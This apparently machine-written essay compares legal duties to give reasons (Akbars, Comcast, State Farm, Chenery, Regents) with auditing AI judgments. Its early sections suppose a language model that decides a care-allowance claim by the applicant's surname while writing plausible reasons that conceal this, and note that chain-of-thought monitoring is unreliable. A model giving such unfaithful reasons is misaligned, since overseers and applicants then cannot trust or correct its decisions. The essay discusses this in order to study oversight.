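# Legal duties to give reasons as a model for auditing AI judgment

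## What is a duty to give reasons, and why compare it with an AI's explanations?

A duty to give reasons is a legal requirement that a decision-maker state the grounds of a decision so that others can check it. Most legal systems have some form of this duty. *Thoughts on the Black Box* (Slosser, 2022) lists the Danish *begrundelse*, the German *Begründung* and the French *motivation*. French judges have had to give reasons since 1790, when revolutionary legislators who distrusted the old royal courts required every judgment to set out "the reasons that determined the judge" (Cohen, 2012, *Reason-Giving in Court Practice*). Common-law judges have not recognised a universal duty, but they find one where fairness requires it. The London barristers' chambers 11KBW, summarising a 2024 judgment of the Privy Council, reports a trend towards finding it more often. Lawyers and computer scientists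 have recently proposed the duty as a model for supervising AI systems, which can produce a decision and a paragraph of reasons for it in seconds.

Suppose a woman applies to her local council for a care allowance, which is open to anyone who needs substantial help with daily living. A caseworker reads her file and refuses, giving a short paragraph of reasons: she cooks her own meals, and her doctor wrote in March that she walks to the shops alone, so she does not need substantial help. Now suppose the council gives the same file to a large language model, an AI system trained on large amounts of text to generate text, and it recommends refusal with a nearly identical paragraph. Whether the two paragraphs deserve the same trust depends on what a paragraph of reasons is supposed to do and on how each one was produced.

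### What the duty is for

A recent British case shows what goes wrong when a decision comes without reasons. In January 2023 immigration officers inspected a restaurant in Middlesbrough and found a man working there after his permission to stay in the country had expired. The Home Secretary fined the company that ran the restaurant £15,000. An employer can be fined on any one of three mutually exclusive grounds: the worker never had permission to stay, the permission was invalid or had lapsed, or it carried a condition barring the job. The penalty notice listed all three, joined by "or". The company's solicitor asked for evidence and got none. Officials later named the barring condition as their ground, then filed evidence that the permission had lapsed, and finally maintained that both applied.

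Two lower courts upheld the fine, but the UK Supreme Court held the notice invalid in *Akbars Restaurant (Middlesborough) Limited v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2026). Lord Sales, writing for all five judges, reasoned that a person whom the state punishes has a right to know why, and that having to explain "imposes appropriate discipline on the state". He also argued that an employer who does not know which ground officials relied on cannot tell whether to appeal or what evidence to bring. The Home Secretary also may not defend the fine on appeal with a ground that the notice left out. That rule matters for the comparison with AI because a language model asked twice for its reasons can give two different sets.

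Judges tend to take for granted that having to give reasons disciplines their decisions. In an English judgment reported in 2000, quoted in 33 Bedford Row's *Court / Tribunal duty to give adequate reasons for decision (Collatory Case)*, the court reasoned that the requirement "concentrates the mind" and makes a decision much more likely to rest soundly on the evidence. Katz and Zamir (2025), in *Law, Justice and Reason-Giving*, are more careful, saying only that writing reasons out and being answerable for them would be expected to make judges deliberate more and keep closer to the law. This is a psychological claim that experiments can test, and one part of it could apply to an AI without the other. A model that writes before it answers may benefit from the writing, but it has no career to lose if its reasons turn out to be bad.

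Reasons also help people who read the decision later. In a 1987 judgment discussed in *The Constitutional Duty to Give Reasons for Judicial Decisions* (2017), the Australian judge McHugh wanted reasons to show the parties how far a judge had understood and accepted their arguments, and to let appeal courts and the public scrutinise the result. Deeks (2020), in *Secret Reason-Giving*, makes the same point about agencies, which publish reasons for their rules so that the people affected can assess them.

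McHugh's remaining purpose was to support the common law method, in which judges build up rules from earlier decisions. Schauer's *Thinking Like a Lawyer* (2009) explains how reasons make this possible. A reason is nearly always broader than the decision it supports. A council that refuses an allowance because the applicant cooks and shops alone has in effect announced a rule for everyone who does the same. Schauer likens giving a reason to making a promise, because the court takes on a "prima facie commitment" to follow that reason in later cases unless it can point to a relevant difference.

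Courts do break such commitments. In *Shelley v. Kraemer* (1948), the US Supreme Court struck down racially restrictive property covenants on the ground that private discrimination becomes the state's action once a court enforces it. The Court was later unwilling to apply that reasoning to wills, trusts and trespass. Lawyers can call such inconsistency unprincipled because the earlier reason is in writing. Schauer points out that being committed by their reasons gives judges who want to stay free in future cases a motive to give narrow reasons, or none.

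Finally, giving reasons can show respect for the person who loses. Cohen and colleagues watched ten days of deportation hearings in a French administrative court in 2006 and interviewed seven of its judges. One judge always stated her reasons to the man in front of her to "humanize" the decision. Most of the seven said they wrote partly for the claimant and partly to avoid reversal by the appeal court. Cohen doubted that a duty to give reasons can guarantee any particular benefit, because so much depends on whom the judge imagines as the reader.

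### Judgments and explanations from a model

Nobody can look up whether a given person needs "substantial help", or check the council's answer the way they would check a sum or run a program against its tests. An AI system's verdict, score or recommendation on such a question is an AI judgment. Anyone who wants to check an AI judgment has to rely on the reasons given for it, much as they would with a decision by a judge or an official.

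How those reasons relate to the verdict depends partly on when the model writes them. A language model produces its output in small pieces and computes each piece from the text before it. If the model works through the file in writing and then gives a verdict, the working is a chain of thought, and the verdict can depend on it. If the model gives its verdict and someone then asks why, the reply is an after-the-fact explanation, which cannot have helped produce the verdict but may still describe what did. Even when the chain of thought comes first, the verdict may not depend on it. The applicant's name may already have determined that the model will refuse, even though the model then writes a chain of thought that gives respectable reasons for refusing.

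*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) describes an extreme form of after-the-fact explanation, in which one component makes the decision and a separate component, trained on sample explanations, writes the justification. The second component learns what a good explanation looks like, but nothing guarantees that its text matches how the decision was made. Human judges may have the same problem. Schauer thinks that many judicial opinions, maybe most, are not fully candid and give legal support for an outcome the judge reached on other grounds.

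### Adequate, accurate and faithful reasons

A reviewer can ask separately whether the reasons in either of the council's letters are adequate, accurate and faithful. Adequate reasons would support the decision if they were true. Accurate reasons contain only true factual statements and correct citations. Faithful reasons report what actually produced the decision. The rules and the file are enough to check adequacy and accuracy. A refusal on the ground that the applicant moved to the area two years ago would be inadequate, since no rule depends on when an applicant moved there. If the doctor had actually written that she walks to the shops with her daughter, the paragraph would be inaccurate.

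Suppose the paragraph passes both checks. The applicant does cook, the doctor did write that she shops alone, and a sensible official could refuse on those facts. Suppose also that the model would have recommended the allowance if her surname had been more familiar and the file otherwise identical. The reasons are then adequate and accurate but not faithful, because they leave out something that decided the case. A reader can't detect this from the letter alone. Finding it requires a counterfactual test, which means running the decision again with one fact changed to see whether that fact mattered.

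The idea of a faithful explanation comes from AI research. Jacovi and Goldberg adopted two definitions from earlier work and argued that researchers should stop conflating them. An explanation is plausible if people find it convincing, and faithful if it accurately reflects the process by which the model reached its output. Their invented example shows that a useful explanation can be entirely unfaithful. A system explains its answers by highlighting words in the text. It highlights random content words when the answer is right and random punctuation marks when the answer is wrong. The sensible-looking highlights convince users more easily, so users do better at their task, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the model reached its answer.

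Plausible reasons need not even be accurate. A letter that cites an invented doctor's note is plausible until somebody opens the file.

Jacovi and Goldberg argue that human opinion should play no part in measuring faithfulness, because a person who could recognise a faithful explanation would already understand the model and would not need one. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) still uses the distinction, and ties faithfulness to counterfactual tests instead of a reader's sense of what sounds right. Both papers treat faithfulness as a matter of degree. Every explanation is an approximation and loses information, so none would meet a standard of perfect faithfulness.

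It is less clear than the law's language suggests whether reasons must be faithful. The French statute of 1790 called for the reasons that determined the judge, and in the restaurant case Lord Sales read the legislation as requiring the Home Secretary "to explain her thought process". But the penalty notice was defective on its face because it gave three mutually exclusive grounds for one fine, so no judge had to inquire what the officials had been thinking.

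Slosser argues that the law requires officials to give the legal basis of a decision, in a form that the applicant can use in an appeal or a new application. It does not require a causal account, so a caseworker need not describe how her brain weighed the criteria or how she overcame her biases. Slosser would hold machines to the same standard, "no more, no less", and proposes a test modelled on the Turing test. A person and a machine each draft a decision on the same case. A senior official, not knowing which is which, bases the final decision on the more convincing draft. That decision then becomes part of the machine's training data.

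By Jacovi and Goldberg's standards, this test measures plausibility, and the machine would be learning to convince. Slosser can reply that the chance to challenge a decision against its legal basis is what protects citizens, whatever caused the decision. This helps an applicant whose refusal was wrong on the file, but it does little for the applicant with the unfamiliar surname, whose file would have supported either outcome. Such borderline cases are common where there is no answer key, and a competent writer can find adequate and accurate reasons for either result. Slosser limits the proposal to routine written decisions with many similar precedents, and concedes that it may entrench a standard of explanation that often amounts to boilerplate.

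### The proposal to borrow the legal model

Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026), in *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*, go further than Slosser and offer legal reason-giving as a model for human oversight of AI in general. Their paper surveys what they call legal alignment, the effort to design AI systems that follow legal rules, principles and methods. Much of it concerns the content of the law (an AI agent writing advertisements should not commit fraud) or the use of legal interpretation to settle what a vague safety rule means. The argument about reasons starts from the problem of delegation. The public cannot watch agencies, company directors or trustees in real time, and these actors have specialised expertise and wide discretion. Making them give reasons partly compensates for that, and it respects the autonomy and rationality of the people their decisions affect.

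The same difficulty is greater with AI systems, because their workings may defy human understanding. Kolt and colleagues therefore suggest that the legal institutions of reason-giving "could serve as a blueprint for developing mechanisms to enable human oversight". They write that technical methods such as monitoring a model's chain of thought could help, but are "often unreliable" and don't adequately capture the reasons for a model's outputs. They suggest requiring AI systems to provide legally valid justifications, as the law expects of human decision-makers, a requirement that might keep advanced systems in check even where direct human oversight is no longer practical.

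The warning is about whether reasons are faithful, meaning that they reflect how the model actually decided, but the suggested remedy requires only that they be legally adequate. A model could give a legally valid justification every time and still decide by surname. The value of the blueprint therefore depends on how much of legal review's effectiveness comes from faithful reasons, and how much comes from other safeguards, such as the reviewer's access to the evidence and the rule against switching grounds on appeal.

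Three legal doctrines make good test cases because, under each of them, an expert's authority alone is not enough to justify a decision. A US federal judge must conduct a "rigorous analysis" of the evidence, including the conclusions of the parties' experts, before letting a few people sue on behalf of many in a class action. Under arbitrary-and-capricious review, a court can set aside a specialist agency's decision if the agency has not explained it reasonably, however well qualified its staff are. Judges are experts too, and for many of their own rulings they must write a reasoned opinion that a higher court can check.

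## What must a judge examine before certifying a class action?

A class action lets a few people sue on behalf of many others who have the same complaint but take no part in the case. In US federal courts, a judge must certify that the group meets the conditions in Rule 23 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure. The group must be too large for everyone to join the suit. Its members' claims must share a question of law or fact (commonality), and the people suing must have claims typical of the group's and be able to represent the rest fairly. In most suits for money, the judge must also find that the shared questions outweigh those that differ from person to person (predominance), and that a class action is better than other ways of handling the dispute.

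Most disputes are over predominance, which is whether the questions common to the class outweigh the individual ones. Suppose some chemical companies secretly agree on prices. Whether they agreed has the same answer for every customer, but whether the agreement made a particular customer pay more may depend on that customer's contract, so thousands of customers could need thousands of separate inquiries. Each side hires an economist, and the judge, who is usually not an economist, has to decide whether a single body of evidence could prove harm to every customer.

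### How "rigorous analysis" got its meaning

In *General Telephone v. Falcon* (1982), the US Supreme Court held that a judge may certify a class only if "satisfied, after a rigorous analysis," that the group meets the conditions for certification. Mariano Falcon, a Mexican-American employee, alleged that his employer had denied him promotion because of his ethnicity, and the trial judge let him sue on behalf of Mexican-American job applicants as well. The Supreme Court rejected that arrangement. The Washington Legal Foundation's *Class Certification and Rule 702* (2026) quotes the Court's further statement that a judge may sometimes need "to probe behind the pleadings" (the papers in which the parties set out their claims).

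The Court did not explain how far judges should probe. It had said in *Eisen v. Carlisle & Jacquelin* (1974) that Rule 23 gave them no authority to hold a preliminary inquiry into the merits, meaning who ought to win. Some judges concluded that they should take the plaintiffs' account largely on trust.

The Third Circuit's *In re Hydrogen Peroxide Antitrust Litigation* (2008) ended that practice in one of the regional federal appeals courts. Buyers of hydrogen peroxide, a bleach used mostly in papermaking, accused its manufacturers of fixing prices for eleven years. Their economist, John Beyer, argued that a conspiracy would have hurt every buyer because a few firms made a uniform product whose prices moved together. He proposed two methods that might measure the harm but had not carried out either. The manufacturers' economist, Janusz Ordover, examined individual sales and found that among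 customers who bought the most common grades from the same producer in the same year, prices were as likely to fall as to rise.

The trial judge certified the class without addressing Ordover's figures. He thought the buyers needed only a "threshold showing", and that a court in doubt "should err in favor of allowing the class". The Third Circuit set aside his order and sent the case back. It held that a judge must find each fact necessary for certification more likely than not to be true. The judge must also resolve any dispute that bears on certification, even if a jury will later face the same dispute at trial. And the judge must weigh the expert evidence on both sides, because otherwise, the court warned, quoting the Seventh Circuit, plaintiffs could get a class "just by hiring a competent expert".

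The Supreme Court took a similar approach in *Wal-Mart v. Dukes* (2011), a suit on behalf of about 1.5 million women who alleged discrimination in pay and promotion. The Court held that plaintiffs must prove they meet Rule 23, even if the proof overlaps with the merits, which "cannot be helped". The answer to a common question must settle something central to every claim "in one stroke". The women's sociologist had testified that Wal-Mart's culture left it vulnerable to bias, but he could not say whether stereotypes affected 0.5% or 95% of its employment decisions, and the Court disregarded his evidence. It did not need to find him wrong about the culture, because his opinion could not explain why each woman had lost out, which was the question the women needed to answer.

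### A damages model for a case that had changed

Two years later, the U.S. Supreme Court's *Comcast Corp. v. Behrend* (2013) applied the standard to a statistical model. Comcast had bought and swapped cable systems until, the plaintiffs alleged, its share of subscribers around Philadelphia had gone from 23.9% to 69.5%. The suit covered more than two million current and former subscribers. They offered four theories of how the deals had raised their bills:

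- Comcast kept local sports from satellite companies, which then won fewer customers.
- It deterred "overbuilders", companies that lay a second cable network where one already exists.
- It left customers with fewer rival prices to compare.
- It gained bargaining power over the companies that supply programmes.

The trial judge decided that the subscribers could prove only the overbuilder theory with shared evidence, and limited the class action to it.

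Their damages expert, James McClave, built a regression model, a statistical method for estimating how much different factors contribute to an outcome. He compared Philadelphia prices with prices in counties where Comcast had a smaller share. He estimated that Philadelphia subscribers would have paid 13.1% less without the company's conduct, and he put the total damages at $875,576,662. But his comparison assumed a market free of all four distortions. On a $50 bill, the overcharge would be $6.55, and the model could not show how much of that came from the lack of overbuilders and how much from, say, satellite companies' lack of sports programming. McClave admitted this at the hearing.

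The Supreme Court overturned the certification by five votes to four. Justice Scalia reasoned that the subscribers could now win damages only for deterred overbuilding, so their model had to measure those damages and no others. People in one county might have overpaid because satellite companies stayed weak, and people in the next because of Comcast's bargaining power. The appeal court had refused to hear this objection because it concerned the merits. Scalia replied that this approach would allow any method that covered the whole class, "no matter how arbitrary the measurements may be". Lawyers often describe the requirement by saying that the model must fit the theory of harm. McClave's method might have been sound for the case the subscribers first brought, but nobody rebuilt the model after the judge narrowed the case.

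Justices Ginsburg and Breyer, writing for the four dissenters, thought the model did fit. The trial judge had asked both sides to brief the problem and had found that dropping three theories left the model intact. The dissenters regarded this as a finding of fact about how the model worked, and the Supreme Court normally leaves such findings alone when two courts have agreed on them. They also reasoned that if the three rejected theories had no effect on prices, as Comcast itself had argued, the whole overcharge must have come from deterring new competitors.

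That argument works only if Comcast was right about prices, and no court had found that it was. The trial judge had rejected the three theories because the class could not prove them with common evidence, so the conduct they described might still have raised some people's bills. The dissenters had a stronger argument that the ruling was narrow. The subscribers had never disputed that they needed a single method for measuring everyone's damages. In most cases, the dissenters pointed out, a court can decide liability for the whole class and work out damages person by person. They therefore called the decision "good for this day and case only", but later courts have read it more broadly.

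### When an expert's word is not enough

Comcast had not objected in time to the admissibility of McClave's evidence, so the Court did not rule on it. The Supreme Court had addressed that separate question in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow* (1993), where it told federal judges to exclude expert testimony unless its methods are reliable, and to consider factors such as whether anyone has tested the method and how often it goes wrong.

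*General Electric v. Joiner* (1997) concerned whether an expert's data supported the expert's conclusion. An electrician with lung cancer blamed chemicals he had handled at work. His experts relied partly on studies in which infant mice received massive doses and developed a different kind of tumour. The Court held that a judge need not admit an opinion connected to the data "only by the ipse dixit of the expert", meaning the expert's say-so. A judge may therefore exclude an opinion based on respectable studies if only the expert's authority links them to the conclusion.

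Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence now contains these requirements, and a federal rules committee has proposed extending them to machine-generated evidence. A 2023 amendment spelled out that whoever offers the expert must show the judge that the testimony more likely than not meets them, including the requirement that the opinion reflect a reliable application of the method to the facts of the case. Some judges had been leaving the question of reliable application to the jury.

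The Third Circuit has said that a judge may admit an expert's opinion and then find it unpersuasive, so admitting the expert does not settle certification. Courts disagree about whether a judge may certify a class on expert evidence that has not passed the full *Daubert* test. In *Dukes* the Supreme Court doubted a trial judge's view that *Daubert* did not apply at this stage, and several appeal courts acted on that doubt, according to an article on JD Supra. Johnson & Johnson Consumer Inc. (2026), petitioning the Supreme Court to resolve the disagreement, counted five circuits that require full review and two, the Eighth and the Ninth, that require only a limited check. The five circuits reason that testimony too unreliable for a trial cannot prove anything at certification either.

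Narguess Noohi bought a moisturiser labelled "oil-free" and sued Johnson & Johnson Consumer Inc., alleging that the product contained oils. Her economist, Wade Roberts, proposed to measure buyers' losses with a consumer survey. When she asked for certification, nobody had written the survey questions or chosen whom to ask, and a second expert, whom Noohi had not named, was to do much of that work. Roberts called his methodology "very preliminary". The Ninth Circuit upheld the certification in 2025. On the company's reading of the cases, most other circuits would have required Roberts to develop his opinion before certification. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Johnson & Johnson Consumer Inc. v. Noohi* (2026) records that the Supreme Court turned down the petition in April 2026, so the circuits remain split.

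The Ninth Circuit's check can still defeat certification. Kilpatrick's *Ninth Circuit Reverses Class Certification in Deceptive Advertising Litigation* describes a 2026 case about the marketing of eggs. The trial judge had excluded the plaintiffs' expert on industry standards but certified the class anyway. The Ninth Circuit agreed with the exclusion but reversed the certification, because without the expert the plaintiffs had no common proof left.

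### Which disputes can wait for the jury?

The question in *Olean v. Bumble Bee* (2022) was how much of an expert dispute a judge has to resolve. The three largest suppliers of packaged tuna in the United States had admitted fixing prices, and grocery chains and other buyers sued them. The direct buyers' economist, Russell Mangum, used a regression model to argue that the conspiracy had raised prices across the class. StarKist (2022), one of the suppliers, complained to the Supreme Court that Mangum had no proof of harm to 5.5% of these buyers, and that its own expert put the share as high as 28%. The trial judge heard the experts over three days and called the criticisms serious, but she certified the class, ruling that "determining which expert is correct is beyond the scope of this Motion".

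Eleven Ninth Circuit judges, sitting en banc (an enlarged panel for important cases), upheld the certification over two dissents. They agreed with the Third Circuit that plaintiffs must prove the Rule 23 conditions on the balance of the evidence, and that a judge may weigh rival experts. But the judge may do so only to decide whether the evidence can answer the question for the whole class at once, and may not refuse certification merely because the plaintiffs' answer seems unlikely to win. A jury that believed Mangum's model could find harm across the class; otherwise, the claims would all fail together.

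Judge Lee replied in dissent that the case would probably never reach a jury, because companies almost always settle once a judge certifies a class. He added that if 28% of the buyers had lost nothing, someone would have to find out which ones, and common questions would no longer predominate. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in November 2022 (Nordby, *The Sea of Tuna Decisions*).

The majority's distinction works well when an objection to a model applies equally to every member of the class. It is harder to maintain against the tuna companies' objection that Mangum's averages concealed differences between large and small buyers. To decide whether such a model can be used to answer the question for every member, a judge must decide, at least in part, whether that objection is right. The en banc court responded that regression models of this type can allow for such differences,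 and that the trial judge had considered the experts' disagreements closely enough to satisfy herself that this one could.

### What was missing in recent cases

In the Sixth Circuit's *Speerly v. General Motors* (2025), the problem was the word "defect". Car buyers complained that an eight-speed automatic transmission made some cars shudder and others lurch. The trial judge certified 26 statewide groups with about 800,000 members and 59 legal claims in total. He identified three questions common to all: whether the transmissions had defects, whether General Motors knew, and whether the defects were material.

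The appeal court, also sitting en banc, vacated the order by nine votes to seven. Depending on the claim, a "defect" could mean something that made the car unreasonably dangerous, made it unfit for ordinary use, or lowered its value. Evidence about the transmission's design might settle one of these questions for every buyer, while another might depend on whether a particular driver had felt a light punch or a violent lurch. The trial judge had not gone through the claims one by one to identify what the buyers had to prove and which parts they could prove with the same evidence.

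The dissenting judges feared this would mean a "rote explication of every element for every cause of action". Chief Judge Sutton answered for the majority that at the commonality stage the buyers need only one shared question for each claim, as long as it bears on something they must prove. He added that "rigorous" referred to the substance and process of the analysis, not the effort behind it. The trial judge had plainly worked hard, and the court did not object that his discussion of commonality was one page long.

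Some of the missing analysis concerned evidence. Many of the state laws require buyers to show that they relied on something the company said or left out. The plaintiffs had offered testimony from 33 customers that they would not have bought the car had they known about the problem, which Sutton described as "merely 33 down with at least 799,967 interviews to go". The Sixth Circuit also told the trial judge to check the damages model against *Comcast*. The model assumed that every buyer had overpaid, but under some states' laws a buyer whose car never showed the problem has no claim.

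Two appeal courts overturned certifications on consecutive days in July 2026, according to the law firm Reed Smith's *No “participation trophies” in class actions*. In one case, Boeing's shareholders had alleged dozens of false statements about safety. Their expert listed several ways of valuing the losses without choosing one. In a further report, he applied one constant percentage, derived from a single emergency landing, to statements on different subjects over several years. The Fourth Circuit reversed, citing *Comcast*. In the other case, health insurers and similar payers accused the maker of the diabetes drug Avandia of misleading doctors about its risks to the heart. They relied partly on a fall in prescriptions after a study publicised those risks. The Third Circuit held that this showed only a correlation, and that the payers needed a method that could separate the effect of the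 alleged fraud from doctors' other reasons for prescribing a drug.

The Ninth Circuit vacated a class certification in a dispute over pension-plan fees because the trial judge had not rigorously analysed whether the people suing were typical and adequate representatives of the class, according to Mealey's *9th Circuit Vacates ERISA Class Certification Over Typicality, Adequacy Questions* (2026).

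### A trial before the trial?

This examination is expensive, and it happens before anyone has decided whether the defendant did anything wrong. In the tuna case, each of the three groups of buyers brought its own economist, and the defendants brought theirs in response. Plaintiffs must pay for a worked-out model before they know whether they will have a class. The judge's findings at this stage do not bind the jury, so the same experts may have to argue the same points again at trial. The Second Circuit, in a passage the Third Circuit adopted, acknowledged the risk of "a protracted mini-trial" and gave judges considerable discretion to limit the evidence and the length of the hearing.

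Courts accept the burden because certification is usually the last time anybody tests these premises. A judge can take a complaint's allegations as true at the outset because later stages will examine them. If the defendant settles after certification, there is no comparable examination, and a defendant facing hundreds of thousands of claims at once may settle even a weak case. Refusing certification can just as easily end a strong case. Until 2003, judges could certify a class conditionally and resolve difficulties later. The rule-makers then removed that option and advised judges to refuse certification if they were not satisfied that the requirements had been met.

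Industry groups go further and argue that delay wastes money. The National Association of Manufacturers' *Myers v. Sazerac* (2026), a brief to the Ninth Circuit, maintains that postponing full Rule 702 review until after certification has caused courts and litigants needless work. Manufacturers are often defendants in these suits and have an obvious interest in early scrutiny, but plaintiffs also have some control over the expense. Sutton observed that the analysis in *Speerly* was laborious because the buyers had put 59 claims into one case. The *Comcast* dissenters pointed out that plaintiffs can ask for a class on liability alone and leave damages for later.

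### What an appeal court can check

In most of these cases, the appeal judges found the fault by comparing documents. In *Comcast* they compared McClave's description of his model with the order that limited the case to overbuilding. In *Hydrogen Peroxide* they searched the trial judge's opinion for a response to Ordover's price data and found none. They were checking whether a method answered the legal question and whether the judge had resolved the parties' dispute. A reviewer can make both checks without being a better economist than the experts, although the split in *Comcast* shows that careful readers can disagree about what a model measures.

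These are mainly tests of whether reasons are adequate. They would catch an assessor who turned down the care-allowance applicant on a score for general health when the rule concerns help with daily living, and an auditor could look for the same mismatch in an AI judgment. They show much less about what moved the decision-maker. The trial judge in *Hydrogen Peroxide* wrote that doubtful cases should go the plaintiffs' way, and the Third Circuit could correct that leaning because he had put it in his opinion. If a judge with the same leaning had not mentioned it, had made a finding on every requirement and had given a sensible reason for preferring Beyer to Ordover, the manufacturers would have had a much weaker appeal.

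## How does a court test an agency's reasons?

US federal agencies set pollution limits, write safety standards for cars and decide which e-cigarettes companies may sell. Judges who know far less about these subjects may still review the decisions. Section 706(2)(A) of the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, now in Title 5 of the U.S. Code, requires a court to set aside an agency action that is "arbitrary, capricious, an abuse of discretion" or otherwise unlawful.

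Arbitrary-and-capricious review applies to choices that the law leaves to the agency. Open Casebook's *Review of Agency Determinations of Policy* gives the example of Congress letting the Federal Aviation Administration choose among several safety technologies for aircraft. The agency must still give reasons for its choice. Whether Congress gave it the power to choose is a separate question of law, and since *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024) judges have had to answer such questions without deferring to the agency. When judges review the choice itself, they ask whether it was "reasonable and reasonably explained", in the Supreme Court's recent phrase, and not whether they would have made the same one.

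### Seatbelts, airbags and four possible faults

In 1967 the Department of Transportation required seatbelts in all new cars, but too few people wore them. The department turned to airbags and automatic belts, called passive restraints because they protect people who do nothing. Automatic belts stay attached to the door and close around the passenger. In 1977 the department ordered carmakers to fit one or the other, starting with large cars in the 1982 model year. Its safety agency, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), estimated that passive restraints could prevent about 12,000 deaths a year.

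In 1981 NHTSA withdrew the rule before it took effect. The agency had expected airbags in 60% of new cars, but carmakers now planned to put automatic belts in about 99%. Owners would be able to detach most of these belts and leave them off. NHTSA concluded that it could not reliably predict even a five-percentage-point rise in belt use, and that such an uncertain benefit did not justify a cost of about $1 billion. Insurers challenged the withdrawal in court.

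In *Motor Vehicle Mfrs. Ass'n of U.S., Inc. v. State Farm* (1983), Justice White, writing for the Supreme Court, listed four faults that would normally make a rule arbitrary:

- The agency relied on factors that Congress did not intend it to consider.
- It entirely failed to consider an important aspect of the problem.
- Its explanation runs counter to the evidence it had.
- The decision is so implausible that neither a difference of view nor expertise could account for it.

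All nine justices agreed that NHTSA had ignored an important aspect of the problem. If drivers were going to detach the belts, the agency could have stopped accepting detachable belts and required airbags, which it still considered effective. The agency never discussed that option in its statement. White added that agencies need not discuss every imaginable alternative. But airbags were already one of the two devices in the rule, so NHTSA could not drop the whole rule just because of a defect in the other.

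The justices split five to four over the detachable belts. NHTSA had surveys in which drivers with automatic belts used their belts more than twice as often as drivers with ordinary ones. It discounted the surveys because many of the cars would not start with the belt undone and their buyers were not typical. White accepted that this judgment was the agency's to make, but he objected that NHTSA had overlooked a difference between the two kinds of belt. An ordinary belt has to be fastened on every trip, whereas an automatic belt, once somebody reattaches it, keeps working until somebody detaches it again. According to the agency's own studies, inertia kept belt use low, but with automatic belts it would increase use. Justice Rehnquist, for the four dissenters on this point, thought the explanation "by no means a model" but adequate, since NHTSA had acknowledged that use would rise a little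 and had decided that the rise was not worth the money.

NHTSA came closest to contradicting its evidence when it rejected belts that nobody could detach, fearing that they would trap people after a crash and anger the public. In 1978, however, it had accepted assurances that passengers could easily get out of such a belt, and the appeal court had found that the evidence contradicted its fear of public anger. White acknowledged that the agency could change its mind if it explained why.

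He found neither of the remaining faults. The statute let NHTSA weigh costs, although he reminded the agency that Congress had put safety first, and he did not call the decision too implausible for an expert to have made. He also accepted that agencies must often act before the evidence is conclusive. But an agency that cites "substantial uncertainty" must explain what the available evidence shows and, in most cases, why it is abandoning a rule before looking for more.

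This is close to what the appeal judges did in the class-action cases. White needed no expertise in crash safety to notice that the reason for dropping belts did not apply to airbags. But the inertia argument required him to think about how drivers behave, and four justices disagreed with him on that point.

### Only the record, and only the original reasons

To decide whether an explanation contradicts the evidence, a court must know what evidence the agency had. In *Citizens to Preserve Overton Park v. Volpe* (1971), the Secretary of Transportation had approved federal money for a motorway through a park in Memphis. A statute allowed this only if there was no feasible and prudent alternative, and he had made no formal findings about alternatives. When local residents sued, the government defended the decision with affidavits written for the lawsuit. The Supreme Court refused to rely on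 them and told the trial court to review the decision on the full record that had been before the Secretary when he made it. Neither side can normally support its case with a study that appeared later.

The court must also judge a decision only by the reasons the agency originally gave. The rule is named after *SEC v. Chenery*, a dispute that reached the Supreme Court twice. The Securities and Exchange Commission had stopped a company's managers from benefiting from shares they bought during a reorganisation, because it believed the courts' rules on fiduciary duty required this. In 1943 the Court held that the Commission had misread those rules. According to *Dodging Chevron's Redux* (Bolinder, 2026), the Court suggested that the Commission might have had the power to do the same thing under its own statute. But the Commission had not relied on that power, so the Court could not uphold the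 order on that basis. The Commission then reached the same result by citing its statutory power, and in 1947 the Court upheld it.

The two rulings show that a court can reject a decision when the agency gives one set of reasons and uphold it when the agency gives another, even though the outcome for the managers is the same. The UK Supreme Court applied a similar rule when it refused to let the Home Secretary defend the restaurant's fine on a ground missing from the notice.

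### When does a fuller explanation become a new one?

*Department of Homeland Security v. Regents of the University of California* (2020) tested how far an agency can expand on its original explanation. Deferred Action for Childhood Arrivals (DACA) allowed about 700,000 people who had come to the United States illegally as children to stay and work for renewable two-year periods. In September 2017 the Attorney General advised that the programme was unlawful, and the next day Elaine Duke, the acting head of the Department of Homeland Security, ended it for that reason. A trial judge found her explanation inadequate and gave the department 90 days to provide a fuller one.

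Duke's successor, Kirstjen Nielsen, replied in June 2018. She left Duke's decision in place and gave three reasons for it. She argued that DACA was illegal, that doubts about its legality made it unwise even if it was legal, and that there were policy reasons to end it, such as sending a message that the government would enforce immigration law against everyone.

Chief Justice Roberts, writing for five justices in *Regents* (2020), held that only the first reason counted. An agency whose explanation fails can elaborate on the reasons it gave at the time, or it can make a new decision with new reasons and follow the procedure that decision requires. Nielsen had chosen to elaborate, so she could not add new reasons. Roberts treated doubts about legality as a new reason too, because an agency might keep a programme that may be illegal but presumably has to do something about one that actually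 is.

The same distinction would apply to the care-allowance letter. If the council had written only that the applicant manages daily tasks alone, it could later list the tasks and point to the doctor's note, but it could not defend the refusal by adding that she has too much in savings. To rely on her savings, it would have to decide her application again and give her a new chance to object.

Justice Kavanaugh, in dissent, saw no purpose in making the department issue a new decision before a court could consider its new reasons. He thought the bar on later reasons applied to lawyers defending an agency in court, not to the agency's own head. Roberts answered that "the problem is the timing, not the speaker". The majority reasoned that the public needs to know the grounds of a decision in time to respond, that late reasons may be merely convenient positions for a lawsuit, and that courts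 and challengers should not have to chase a "moving target".

These are good arguments for fixing the reasons early, but a reason's timing does not establish whether it is faithful. Nielsen's policy grounds may have been what the administration cared about all along, but the Court excluded them without considering whether they were. An official can also write down a pretext on the day of the decision. Judges seldom look for pretexts, although the Supreme Court rejected a stated reason as one in *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019). The timing rule does make it harder for an agency to invent a new justification after a challenger has found a weakness in the first.

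Duke's own memo failed for the same reason as the seatbelt decision. The Attorney General had objected to DACA recipients' eligibility for work permits and other benefits. Duke treated this as a reason to end their protection from deportation as well, without considering whether to keep that protection and end only the benefits.

### Changing course and answering objections

People had also arranged their lives around the programme. The Supreme Court held that Duke had to consider how strong their interests were and weigh them against her policy aims, although she did not have to let them prevail.

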